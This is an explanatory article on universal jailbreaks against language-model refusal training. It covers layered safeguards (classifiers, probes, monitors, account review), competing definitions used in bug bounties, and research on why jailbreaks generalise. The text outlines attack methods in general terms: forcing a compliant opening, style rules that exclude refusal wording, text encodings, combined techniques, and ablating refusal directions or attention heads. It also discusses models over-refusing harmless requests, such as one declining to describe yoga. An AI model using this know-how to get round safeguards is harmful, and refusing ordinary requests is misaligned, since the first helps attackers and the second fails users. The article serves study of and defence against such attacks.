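# Universal jailbreaks against refusal training in language models, and why they are tested on weapons and cyberattack requests

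## Refusal training and the safeguards around it

A universal jailbreak is a reusable way of prompting a language model that gets it to answer most or all of the requests it would otherwise refuse in a harmful domain. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to decline such requests and add automated checks around them. They also run red-teaming exercises, in which authorised testers try to get past these safeguards. The test requests usually concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. Anyone judging the results needs to know which part of a service produced a given refusal, because the parts work and fail in different ways.

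### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually came next more likely. The model learns a good deal of chemistry, biology and programming this way, and it will then continue almost any text it receives, including dangerous text. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests or answer only their safe part.

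In the simplest form of refusal training, the model learns to imitate good answers that the developer has collected, and for a harmful request the good answer is a refusal. Developers also use preference training, in which people or another model pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. This often involves reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers, a separate reward model scores them, and training favours those that scored well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) also describes an OpenAI method called Rule-Based Rewards, which splits the written safety policy into clauses so that the score can reflect particular rules.

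OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the safety training method for its o1 and o3 models, uses the policy more directly. Both are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. To make a training example, the developer gives a reasoning model a user's request and the relevant policy, then records its reasoning and answer. A judge model, also given the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers. The developer trains on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model has to learn to recall and apply the rules without seeing them, and then uses reinforcement learning. The examples can come from the model being trained or from a stronger one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses stronger models as teachers, finds that larger teachers give safer examples, and attributes unsafe behaviour in the trained models to the base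 models they were built from.

As developers first used them, all of these methods taught models to make a yes-or-no decision about the request. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, which the user controls through the wording. This problem is worst for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses and are common in biology and cybersecurity.

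For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI therefore moved to what it calls safe completion, which scores the answer instead of classifying the request. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

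r = h · s

As an invented example, complete but dangerous instructions might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe (s = 1) but nearly useless (say h = 0.1), so its reward is 0.1. A general reply that points the user to a proper manual could score s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, so training will favour it over the other two. OpenAI changed the written policy to match. It was based on whether a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now based on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model still refuses a user who states a plan to hurt someone, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

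Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with another model as grader. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model did better on dual-use prompts and about as well on openly malicious ones, where its safe answers were also more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mild. In biology, it only matched the other model on safety but was about half a point more helpful. The researchers also compared GPT-5 with o3 on 620 biology prompts. Of the answers graded unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's had moderate or high potential for harm, against 42.7% of o3's. But those two models differ in many ways, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's gain in biology comes from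 safe completion. The prompts were also a fixed sample of user traffic, with no attacker adapting to the model's replies, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on explanations and safer alternatives, though its own method keeps the refusal and makes it more constructive. Testers can therefore no longer classify every response as "refused" or "complied", because a long, polite answer may contain nothing of use to an attacker.

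### One request through a deployed system

A graduate student might ask a commercial model why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing, and so might someone who intends harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, gives enough detail to follow such a request from start to finish.

The first safeguards are record-keeping and access control at the account level, which are separate from refusal training. An eligible life-sciences organisation can apply for trusted access, which permits some dual-use help that other users do not get. An account with a record of risky requests may face a stricter configuration. OpenAI tells users of the earlier GPT-5.6 models that a high volume of flagged biology or cybersecurity requests can trigger extra checks on everything the account sends for a while.

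Next, a classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model that sorts text, reads the message. In OpenAI's system, the first classifier is fast and only decides whether the conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. A virus experiment does, so the conversation goes on to a slower and more careful monitor. Anthropic also has classifiers that read requests. When one flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's general-access model of June 2026, Anthropic sends the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester who gets an answer should check which model wrote it.

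The request then reaches the model, which is the only stage where refusal training acts. Astra may answer, give only general information, or decline. OpenAI has also trained Astra to apply a second, more cautious boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky. The account system then determines which boundary applies, and Astra follows it because of its refusal training.

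Further checks run while the model writes. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs probes, detectors that need little computing power and use the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) instead of its text. If a probe flags an answer, the system pauses it on the user's screen until a slower monitor has checked whether the content is harmful. This monitor, a reasoning model trained for the task, assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if the category is high-risk. OpenAI gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of help that this layer restricts beyond what the model is trained to refuse. So even if the model would help the student, the student might see only a notice that the content can't be shown.

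Some safeguards work after a conversation, by reviewing its logs. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, who can restrict or ban those accounts. OpenAI's automated systems also look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal. Later review requires stored data, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 must accept 30 days' data retention.

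Security engineers call this defence in depth. Each layer is imperfect, but an attacker has to beat several. It works best if the layers do not miss the same attacks, and OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers for that reason. The company is also less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it expects building a weapon to take tailored troubleshooting over many steps. By that reasoning, a jailbreak that works once matters much less than one that keeps working across requests.

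### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the assumed attacker

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets help its safeguards should have blocked. "Safeguards" here covers everything in the previous section, from refusal training to log review, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the word in much the same way. OpenAI defines jailbreaks more narrowly, as prompts that get around refusal training, and runs its headline tests on the model alone, with the production classifiers off. Astra withheld unsafe help on 97.3% of the attack prompts about high-risk biology and 91.5% of those about cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol withheld it on 5.8% and 59%, but OpenAI had built the prompts to beat earlier models, so the gap partly reflects its choice of test. These percentages are not estimates of how often an attacker would succeed against the full service, where the other layers also have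 to fail.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections, which people often confuse, have different attackers. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that the model will read on the user's behalf. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The user is then the victim, and the planted request may be harmless in itself, since forwarding email is an ordinary task. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably separate them. The two attacks can overlap, since planted text may contain a jailbreak. OpenAI blurs the terms somewhat by also using "direct" prompt injection to mean a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions,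 but it tests that separately from jailbreaks.

In most jailbreak testing, the attacker is an ordinary user with access to a chat interface or an API, which lets software send requests directly and makes repeated attempts easy to automate. The attacker can write anything, then rephrase and try again. They cannot change the weights or switch off a classifier, and they normally do not see the model's full chain of thought or learn which layer blocked a request. Testers often get more information than this. OpenAI gives its internal red-teamers Astra's chain of thought and the confidential safeguard policies, and shows outside testers which stage blocked them. A jailbreak found with such help is still evidence of a real weakness, though an outsider might have needed much longer to find it.

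Someone who holds a model's weights does not need a jailbreak. The account checks, classifiers and logs run on the developer's servers, so they are absent when someone runs the model on their own machines. Refusal training does travel with the weights, but further training on examples of compliance can undo it at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. The model keeps the underlying knowledge unless the developer left it out of the training data. Developers also rely on being able to separate a model's knowledge from its refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards, and evaluators use such versions to measure what a model could do if fully unblocked. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but differ in the safeguards Anthropic puts around them and in who may use them.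 A test of universal jailbreaks is therefore a test of a model behind a service, and it is of little use for judging a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Missed requests and false positives

Any safeguard that sorts requests can miss a harmful one or block a harmless one, which is called a false positive. Refusing every request would prevent all jailbreaks but make the model useless. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score above which it blocks. Lowering that threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

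Anthropic says it deliberately sets a low threshold for blocking requests. Its cybersecurity classifiers block some requests that the company knows are probably benign. It calls these requests a safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A slightly successful jailbreak therefore tends to unlock only something harmless within the margin. The margin also blocks some users doing legitimate work. At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions on average triggered Fable 5's safeguards, and acknowledged that some of the requests that did so were harmless.

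SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has measured the tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and allowing benign ones. In results that OpenAI published, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. Missed requests therefore fell by about half, while false positives rose almost fivefold. In OpenAI's own tests of the model alone, Astra also gave far fewer unsafe answers to the most severe biology prompts, but made about twice as many needless refusals (2.2% against 1.1%).

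Harmful requests are probably rare, so even a false-positive rate of 4.7% can mean blocking far more innocent questions than harmful ones. If one biology question in a thousand were harmful, and SecureBio's rates held for everyday traffic (they may well not), Astra would block about 57 innocent questions for every harmful one, and GPT-5.6 Sol would block about 15.

A more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests while also missing fewer harmful ones, and developers keep retuning their safeguards after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that cut the number of biology queries the system diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. A decision to block less can also cause such a drop, so the figure needs to be read alongside the rate of missed harmful requests.

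Developers can also set different thresholds for different people. OpenAI tested Astra on defensive security tasks that included writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. The model completed 2.4% of those exploit tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access tier for vetted defenders. This tier spares those defenders most of the false positives, but it creates a new risk, listed in OpenAI's threat model, that an attacker takes over a trusted account.

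## What counts as a universal jailbreak

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 after researchers reported that they had jailbroken it. Anthropic described the finding as only "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (CNAS, 2026). Developers also use the distinction between universal and non-universal jailbreaks to decide which reports earn a bounty and how urgently to respond. But "universal" has at least four meanings, so comparing two test results requires knowing which meaning each tester used.

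### Four meanings of "universal"

Safety testers usually call a jailbreak universal when one method works on most or all of the harmful requests in a single domain, such as biological weapons, against a single model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way in describing the classifiers that Anthropic built to block CBRN requests and the bounty programme that tested them.

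"Universal" can also mean that a method works across several domains, such as nerve agents and malware. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has used the word in both senses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines universal jailbreaks as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests for a given model. Elsewhere, AISI describes them as working across a range of request categories, which is a stronger claim.

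FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, separates these two meanings. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds in at least one of five domains, then count how many it covers. The universal jailbreaks they assembled at random tended to cover only one domain, while those assembled by experts more often covered three or more, so success in one domain is weak evidence of success in the others.

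Some people call a jailbreak universal if it works on many companies' models, which researchers usually call transfer. CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, described a jailbreak named "Inception" that affected eight vendors' assistants, but judged it and a similar jailbreak to be "of low severity on their own". An attacker needs only one model that will help, so a jailbreak that works on every model but gets little harmful help from them may matter less than one that stops a single capable model from refusing anything.

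Finally, a jailbreak can hold or fail over the many turns of a long task. A model working as an agent runs tools and reads the results, and at any step it may refuse or a monitor may step in. The Decoder reports that AISI found a GPT-5.5 jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. That jailbreak was universal across requests and turns, but the result covers only one domain and one model. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of an OpenAI system card by the security vendor Penligent, jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 also lasted through long agent tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking skill intact.

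### Working definitions and their thresholds

Sharma and colleagues start from what a non-expert would need to carry out a complex scientific process. The information has to be reliable, because a novice can't check it. The model has to help with the vast majority of the questions involved, and its answers have to be detailed and specific, since general knowledge is available anyway. They therefore define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that in effect removes the model's safeguards, reliably drawing out highly detailed harmful information on the vast majority of queries in a domain.

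A bounty programme needs a measurable definition of a universal jailbreak. In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defined it as one that got answers to "a defined number of specific harmful questions". In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, the number was ten. The researchers scored each answer against a checklist of key facts, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the score of an average answer from a helpful-only model. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six, but when the researchers required the full detail of a helpful-only answer, none passed on more than five.

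The pass mark in that test is stricter than the written definition. A method that got answers to nine questions out of ten would arguably work on "the vast majority", but it would not have counted. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up study, addresses this by reporting two levels. It used eight questions and the same half-detail standard, and classed a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five questions and as "universal" if it got answers to all eight. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older classifiers, four of them universal, and five in a newer two-stage system, none of them universal. A reader who saw only the universal count would think the bounty had found no serious weakness in the newer system.

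FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), contrasts a universal jailbreak, a "reusable key", with a "lucky one-off". Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. Using a percentage makes it easier to compare request sets of different sizes, and keeps one failure from disqualifying an otherwise powerful method. However, a jailbreak can pass this threshold and still fail on the one request an attacker needs.

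OpenAI's bounties also restrict the form of the attack. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that answered all ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. A team that needed several prompts to answer all ten could earn $10,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the one-prompt rule but used five questions, all on biology. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The one-prompt rule is narrower than Sharma and colleagues' definition, which would also cover a reusable procedure that rewrites each question differently.

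AISI sets no number. Xander Davies, who works on its jailbreak testing, describes a universal jailbreak in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, in contrast to a model saying something toxic once. The recipe has to support harmful processes that take many interactions with the model, an idea that also appears in Sharma and colleagues' paper. AISI says the universal jailbreaks it has found extract information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give.

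That comparison matters because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when they asked normally, but only 49% and 32.3% when they used two jailbreaks that break up the request and disguise the answer. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. A jailbreak like the second could get a reply to every forbidden question and still give unreliable answers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which currently pays for answers to biological questions, therefore treats breadth and detail as separate requirements.

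Anthropic's June 2026 scheme, written mainly for cybersecurity, sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only probably harmless requests that are blocked as a safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and Anthropic usually rates its severity low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. A universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

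These categories have no numerical boundary, so it is unclear where to put a method that unlocks several harmful behaviours but not most of them. In Anthropic's later draft severity scale, breadth (also called universality) is a matter of degree, which avoids this problem. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

### Why reuse matters

Suppose a project needs ten correct answers, and each request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The attacker gets all ten with probability *p*¹⁰. If the attacker can try each request up to three times, the chance of at least one success per request is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, and the chance of getting all ten is (1 − (1 − *p*)³)¹⁰.

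| Success rate per try | All ten, one try each | All ten, up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 75% | 5.6% | 85% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 26% |

With one try at each request, an attacker whose jailbreak works 95% of the time is about ten times as likely to finish the project as one whose jailbreak works 75% of the time. Retries close most of that gap, but the last column assumes that the attacker can recognise a failure. A novice can easily recognise a refusal but may not notice a wrong temperature in a confidently worded answer. Repeated attempts also give the developer's monitoring more chances to flag the account.

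If a prompt had a 75% chance of success on each question, it would pass a five-question test about 24% of the time and a ten-question test about 5.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak under the GPT-5.5 bounty's five-question rules may therefore be a weaker result than one under the GPT-5 bounty's ten-question rules, even if the questions are equally hard.

Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to estimate how much their classifiers reduce an attacker's chance of finishing a project with many steps. They assume that the attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They also assume, based on their most successful red-teamer, that the attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The attacker's chance of completing each step is then 77%, compared with 95% using an unguarded language model. Over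 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% to about two in a million, which they describe as a reduction of five orders of magnitude. Over ten steps, it falls only from 60% to 7%. The large benefit therefore depends on the project being long, and the researchers present the model as an illustration.

The weakest assumption behind all of these figures is that attempts succeed or fail independently. An average success rate of 75% could mean that every request works three times in four. It could also mean that the method always works on some requests and never on others, so retries don't help and a project that needs a blocked answer always fails. Or the whole method might work on three days out of four, perhaps because the developer keeps changing its filters, and an attacker who picked a good day would get all ten answers. Depending on how the failures cluster, the chance of getting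 all ten answers with one try each can be anywhere from 0 to 75%.

In the bounty results, successes clustered on some questions. Four reports succeeded on the most resistant of Sharma and colleagues' ten questions, and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because its successes also cluster. Once an attacker has a method that works, it will probably work on the next request as well.

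The calculation also simplifies real projects in other ways. Steps vary in difficulty and depend on each other, and an attacker can often recover from a bad answer by asking a follow-up question. Some attackers already know part of what they need. An attacker with ten correct answers would still have to do the physical work, so these percentages are not estimates of how likely an attack is.

### Single screenshots and single answers

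People often announce a jailbreak by posting a screenshot of a model's shocking response. The screenshot shows that one request worked once, but not how many attempts came before it or whether the same method would work on another question.

The request may also come from an area that the developer barely defends. Davies says that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful topics. This helps explain how a system card's report of strong safeguards and Twitter users' reports of breaking the model within minutes of its release can both be accurate. AISI has also found that models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

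Since safe completion, a reply that opens by agreeing to help no longer shows that a jailbreak worked, because the answer may be of little use to the attacker. In an example from *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a model asked how to build explosives gives a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture. FAR.AI checks that the model actually complied, that the reply serves the attacker's goal, and that it covers the points on a checklist for that goal. A cropped screenshot rarely shows enough for all of those checks, and most readers could not judge the chemistry.

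The case for focusing on universal jailbreaks applies to harm that takes many steps, but in cybersecurity a single answer is sometimes enough. If a model finds a serious and previously unknown flaw in widely used software, an attacker who turns it into a working exploit can use it against every unpatched copy without going back to the model. It then hardly matters whether the jailbreak can be reused. Under Anthropic's draft scale, reviewers can raise a jailbreak's severity rating because of one especially dangerous output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

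How much a jailbreak must cover also depends on what the attacker already knows. Sharma and colleagues have in mind a novice who needs help throughout, but a trained chemist might be stuck on one step, and a narrow jailbreak that covers that step would be enough. An attacker can also combine several narrow jailbreaks, so testers should report what each person achieved with all their methods together, as well as what the best single method achieved. Sharma and colleagues pooled each participant's reports and found that even the most successful person had fully detailed answers to no more than six of the ten questions, which is reassuring about those classifiers.

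## Why one method can get many different requests past refusal training

A universal jailbreak works on requests that may share nothing except that the model would normally refuse them. The most likely explanation is that many refusals depend on the same learned behaviour, so disrupting it affects them all. Researchers disagree about what that behaviour consists of. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons safeguards fail under particular attacks "insufficiently understood". Much of the detailed evidence comes from small open models, because outsiders cannot inspect the activations of commercial ones.

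### Competing objectives

Chat models are trained in several ways that can conflict. Pretraining favours likely continuations of a text, instruction training favours doing what the user asks, and refusal training favours declining harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue that an attacker can exploit this conflict by surrounding a harmful request with harmless-looking instructions that are hard to follow while refusing. If the training to be helpful outweighs the training to refuse, the model answers. They call this failure competing objectives.

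The researchers tested the idea on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. One attack asked the model to begin its answer with words that a refusal was unlikely to follow. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to seven requests, but to only two when the researchers substituted a neutral opening. A second attack set style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. It worked on eight requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. These controls suggest that the conflict between objectives mattered, since extra text alone had little effect. But the numbers are small, and the first attack never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, so the balance between objectives seems to differ between models.

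Neither side of this conflict depends on the subject of the request. The same instructions can accompany a question about poisons or one about fraud, so a method that gets a model to answer one may well get it to answer the other.

Wei and colleagues think that larger models will have the same problem, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards. Reinforcement learning often penalises a model for drifting too far from its earlier version while also teaching it to refuse. OpenAI's safe-completion reward probably removes part of the conflict, since helpfulness cannot make up for an unsafe answer, but it does not change what the model learned in pretraining.

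### Mismatched generalisation

The other cause Wei and colleagues propose is that refusal training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples than pretraining, which exposes a model to an enormous range of languages, formats and encodings. A request can therefore arrive in a form that the model understands but that its refusal training never covered. The model can still answer the request, but its tendency to refuse does not generalise to the new form.

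The researchers tested this by disguising the 32 requests in a common text encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable here because it could not follow even harmless requests in that encoding. It answered only 3% of the 32 requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear.

The most effective single method combined techniques based on both causes. It worked on 94% of the requests for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude v1.3. On 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks, it worked on 93% for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude v1.3. Those rates are well above the 75% threshold that FAR.AI uses for a universal jailbreak. However, Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy or detail, so the results are weak evidence about whether the method would meet the stricter definitions.

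Claude v1.3 also shows the limits of training against one known form of attack. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed. The model even refused a harmless request phrased as role play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques. The hypothesis was that a model may resist each technique separately but not the combination.

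Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of the commercial models, so their evidence for both causes is indirect. Mismatched generalisation is also easy to propose as an explanation after a jailbreak has worked, because almost any successful jailbreak must differ somehow from the examples in refusal training. Only someone who knows those examples can predict which differences will matter.

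### Refusal in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (models write in tokens, each a word or piece of a word), Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of a model's answer are affected by refusal training. They gave 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of misuse, to two small open chat models, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B. Each model began its reply with the same one or two stock refusal phrases about 96% of the time.

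The researchers then took the pretrained versions of both models, which had no refusal training, and began each response with a refusal phrase for the model to continue. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14.1%. Both models had already learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Refusal training could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening of a response.

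The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is a product of two parts:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the answer, given that opening)

Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking the first factor and leaving the second almost unchanged. Qi and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the chat models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on the text of harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2 7B Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and this rose to 57% with 40 tokens.

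Refusal training can give a model little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not naturally begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful text that would be penalised. Because the model uses the same few openings to refuse requests about fraud, violence and malware, a method that changes the opening can affect its answers to all of them.

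Qi and colleagues also trained the Llama model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After this training, supplying five harmful tokens led to harmful content only 2.8% of the time, and supplying 40 did so 4.5% of the time. The model's general helpfulness scores hardly changed. The training was less effective against text found by an automated search for ways to defeat refusals, where attack success fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same instructions. The shallow effect of refusal training therefore explains part of the weakness, but some attacks work in other ways or overcome the deeper training too.

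*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) confirms that developers can extend the effect. In three models, its staged training suppressed unsafe text at token positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. The models were also more resistant than those with standard training to attacks that supply the start of an answer. Shallow refusal therefore results from particular training methods, and testers can't assume that a new model has it. Qi and colleagues' figures for stock phrases may not hold for safe-completion models either, since these models often give a partial answer instead of a set refusal.

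*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of harmfulness grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs appear mainly at special tokens that the researchers insert, which normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much less at the words of the answer itself. This suggests that the model still detects the harm deep into an answer, but that this information has too little influence on what it writes next.

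### One refusal direction, or several

If we treat a model's activations at one step as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction is a fixed way of moving through that space, raising some activations and lowering others in set proportions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

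r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

They calculated this at many places in each model and kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of examples.

They then ran two tests on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In the first, they erased the part of the activations that lay along the direction as the model ran. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions and now largely complied, while their scores for general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. In the second, they added the direction while the model read harmless instructions, and it began to refuse those. One model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous. Since changing the direction switched refusal off and on, the tests are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal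 and isn't merely correlated with it.

On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the results varied more. Removing the direction from three Qwen models got harmful answers to 78% to 84% of the requests. For three Llama-2 models, the figure was only 4% to 23% with their default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 61% to 80% without that prompt. Something besides this one direction must therefore have contributed to refusal in the Llama models, and Arditi and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

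These interventions require access to the weights, so they are not jailbreaks. To connect them with jailbreak prompts, the researchers examined one piece of automatically generated text that made a small Qwen model comply with harmful requests. Adding the text to those requests reduced the model's activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while adding random text of the same length did not. The parts of the model that normally contribute most to this activation shifted their attention from the request to the added text. This is the most direct evidence for a shared mechanism behind a reusable jailbreak, but it comes from one attack on one model.

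Later work has challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions. They also found that removing one direction could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. They therefore looked for directions that could each be removed without changing the others' strength anywhere in the model, and found several. In one small Gemma model, removing four or more of these together defeated refusal more often than removing the direction found by averaging.

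In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, help with crime, requests for professional advice and questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. But adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

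Removing the directions gave different results. The researchers took prompts that a model had correctly refused, removed one direction, and measured how many of those prompts the model stopped refusing.

| Model | Direction from one kind of refusal | Direction from all 11 kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

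Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a core, and that each kind also has its own features. This account fits what testers see better than a single refusal direction does. A method that suppresses the core could affect many requests at once, while one that suppresses the features of a single kind of refusal would be a narrow jailbreak. The shared core may also help explain why Arditi and colleagues' result was so broad, because they calculated their direction from four different collections of harmful instructions. Joad and colleagues do not claim that their findings hold for much larger models.

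It is also unclear what a "refusal direction" represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in 2025, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction remains. If so, a jailbreak can succeed even when the model still represents the request as harmful, which is one reason developers can use probes to detect harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

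The single direction is still a useful approximation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) calculates one refusal direction per layer for two models of about eight billion parameters and checks that adding and removing it has the expected effects.

### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before it answers has more chance to recognise a harmful request, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment relies on this. But recognising harm does not guarantee a refusal. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from a reasoning model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In several poorly protected models, the estimate rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed about as high as in well-protected models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

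Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Disabling a few of these heads cut attack success to below 10% in poorly protected models. Because the drop happens at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning, which are the same for every request, it could weaken refusals across many topics.

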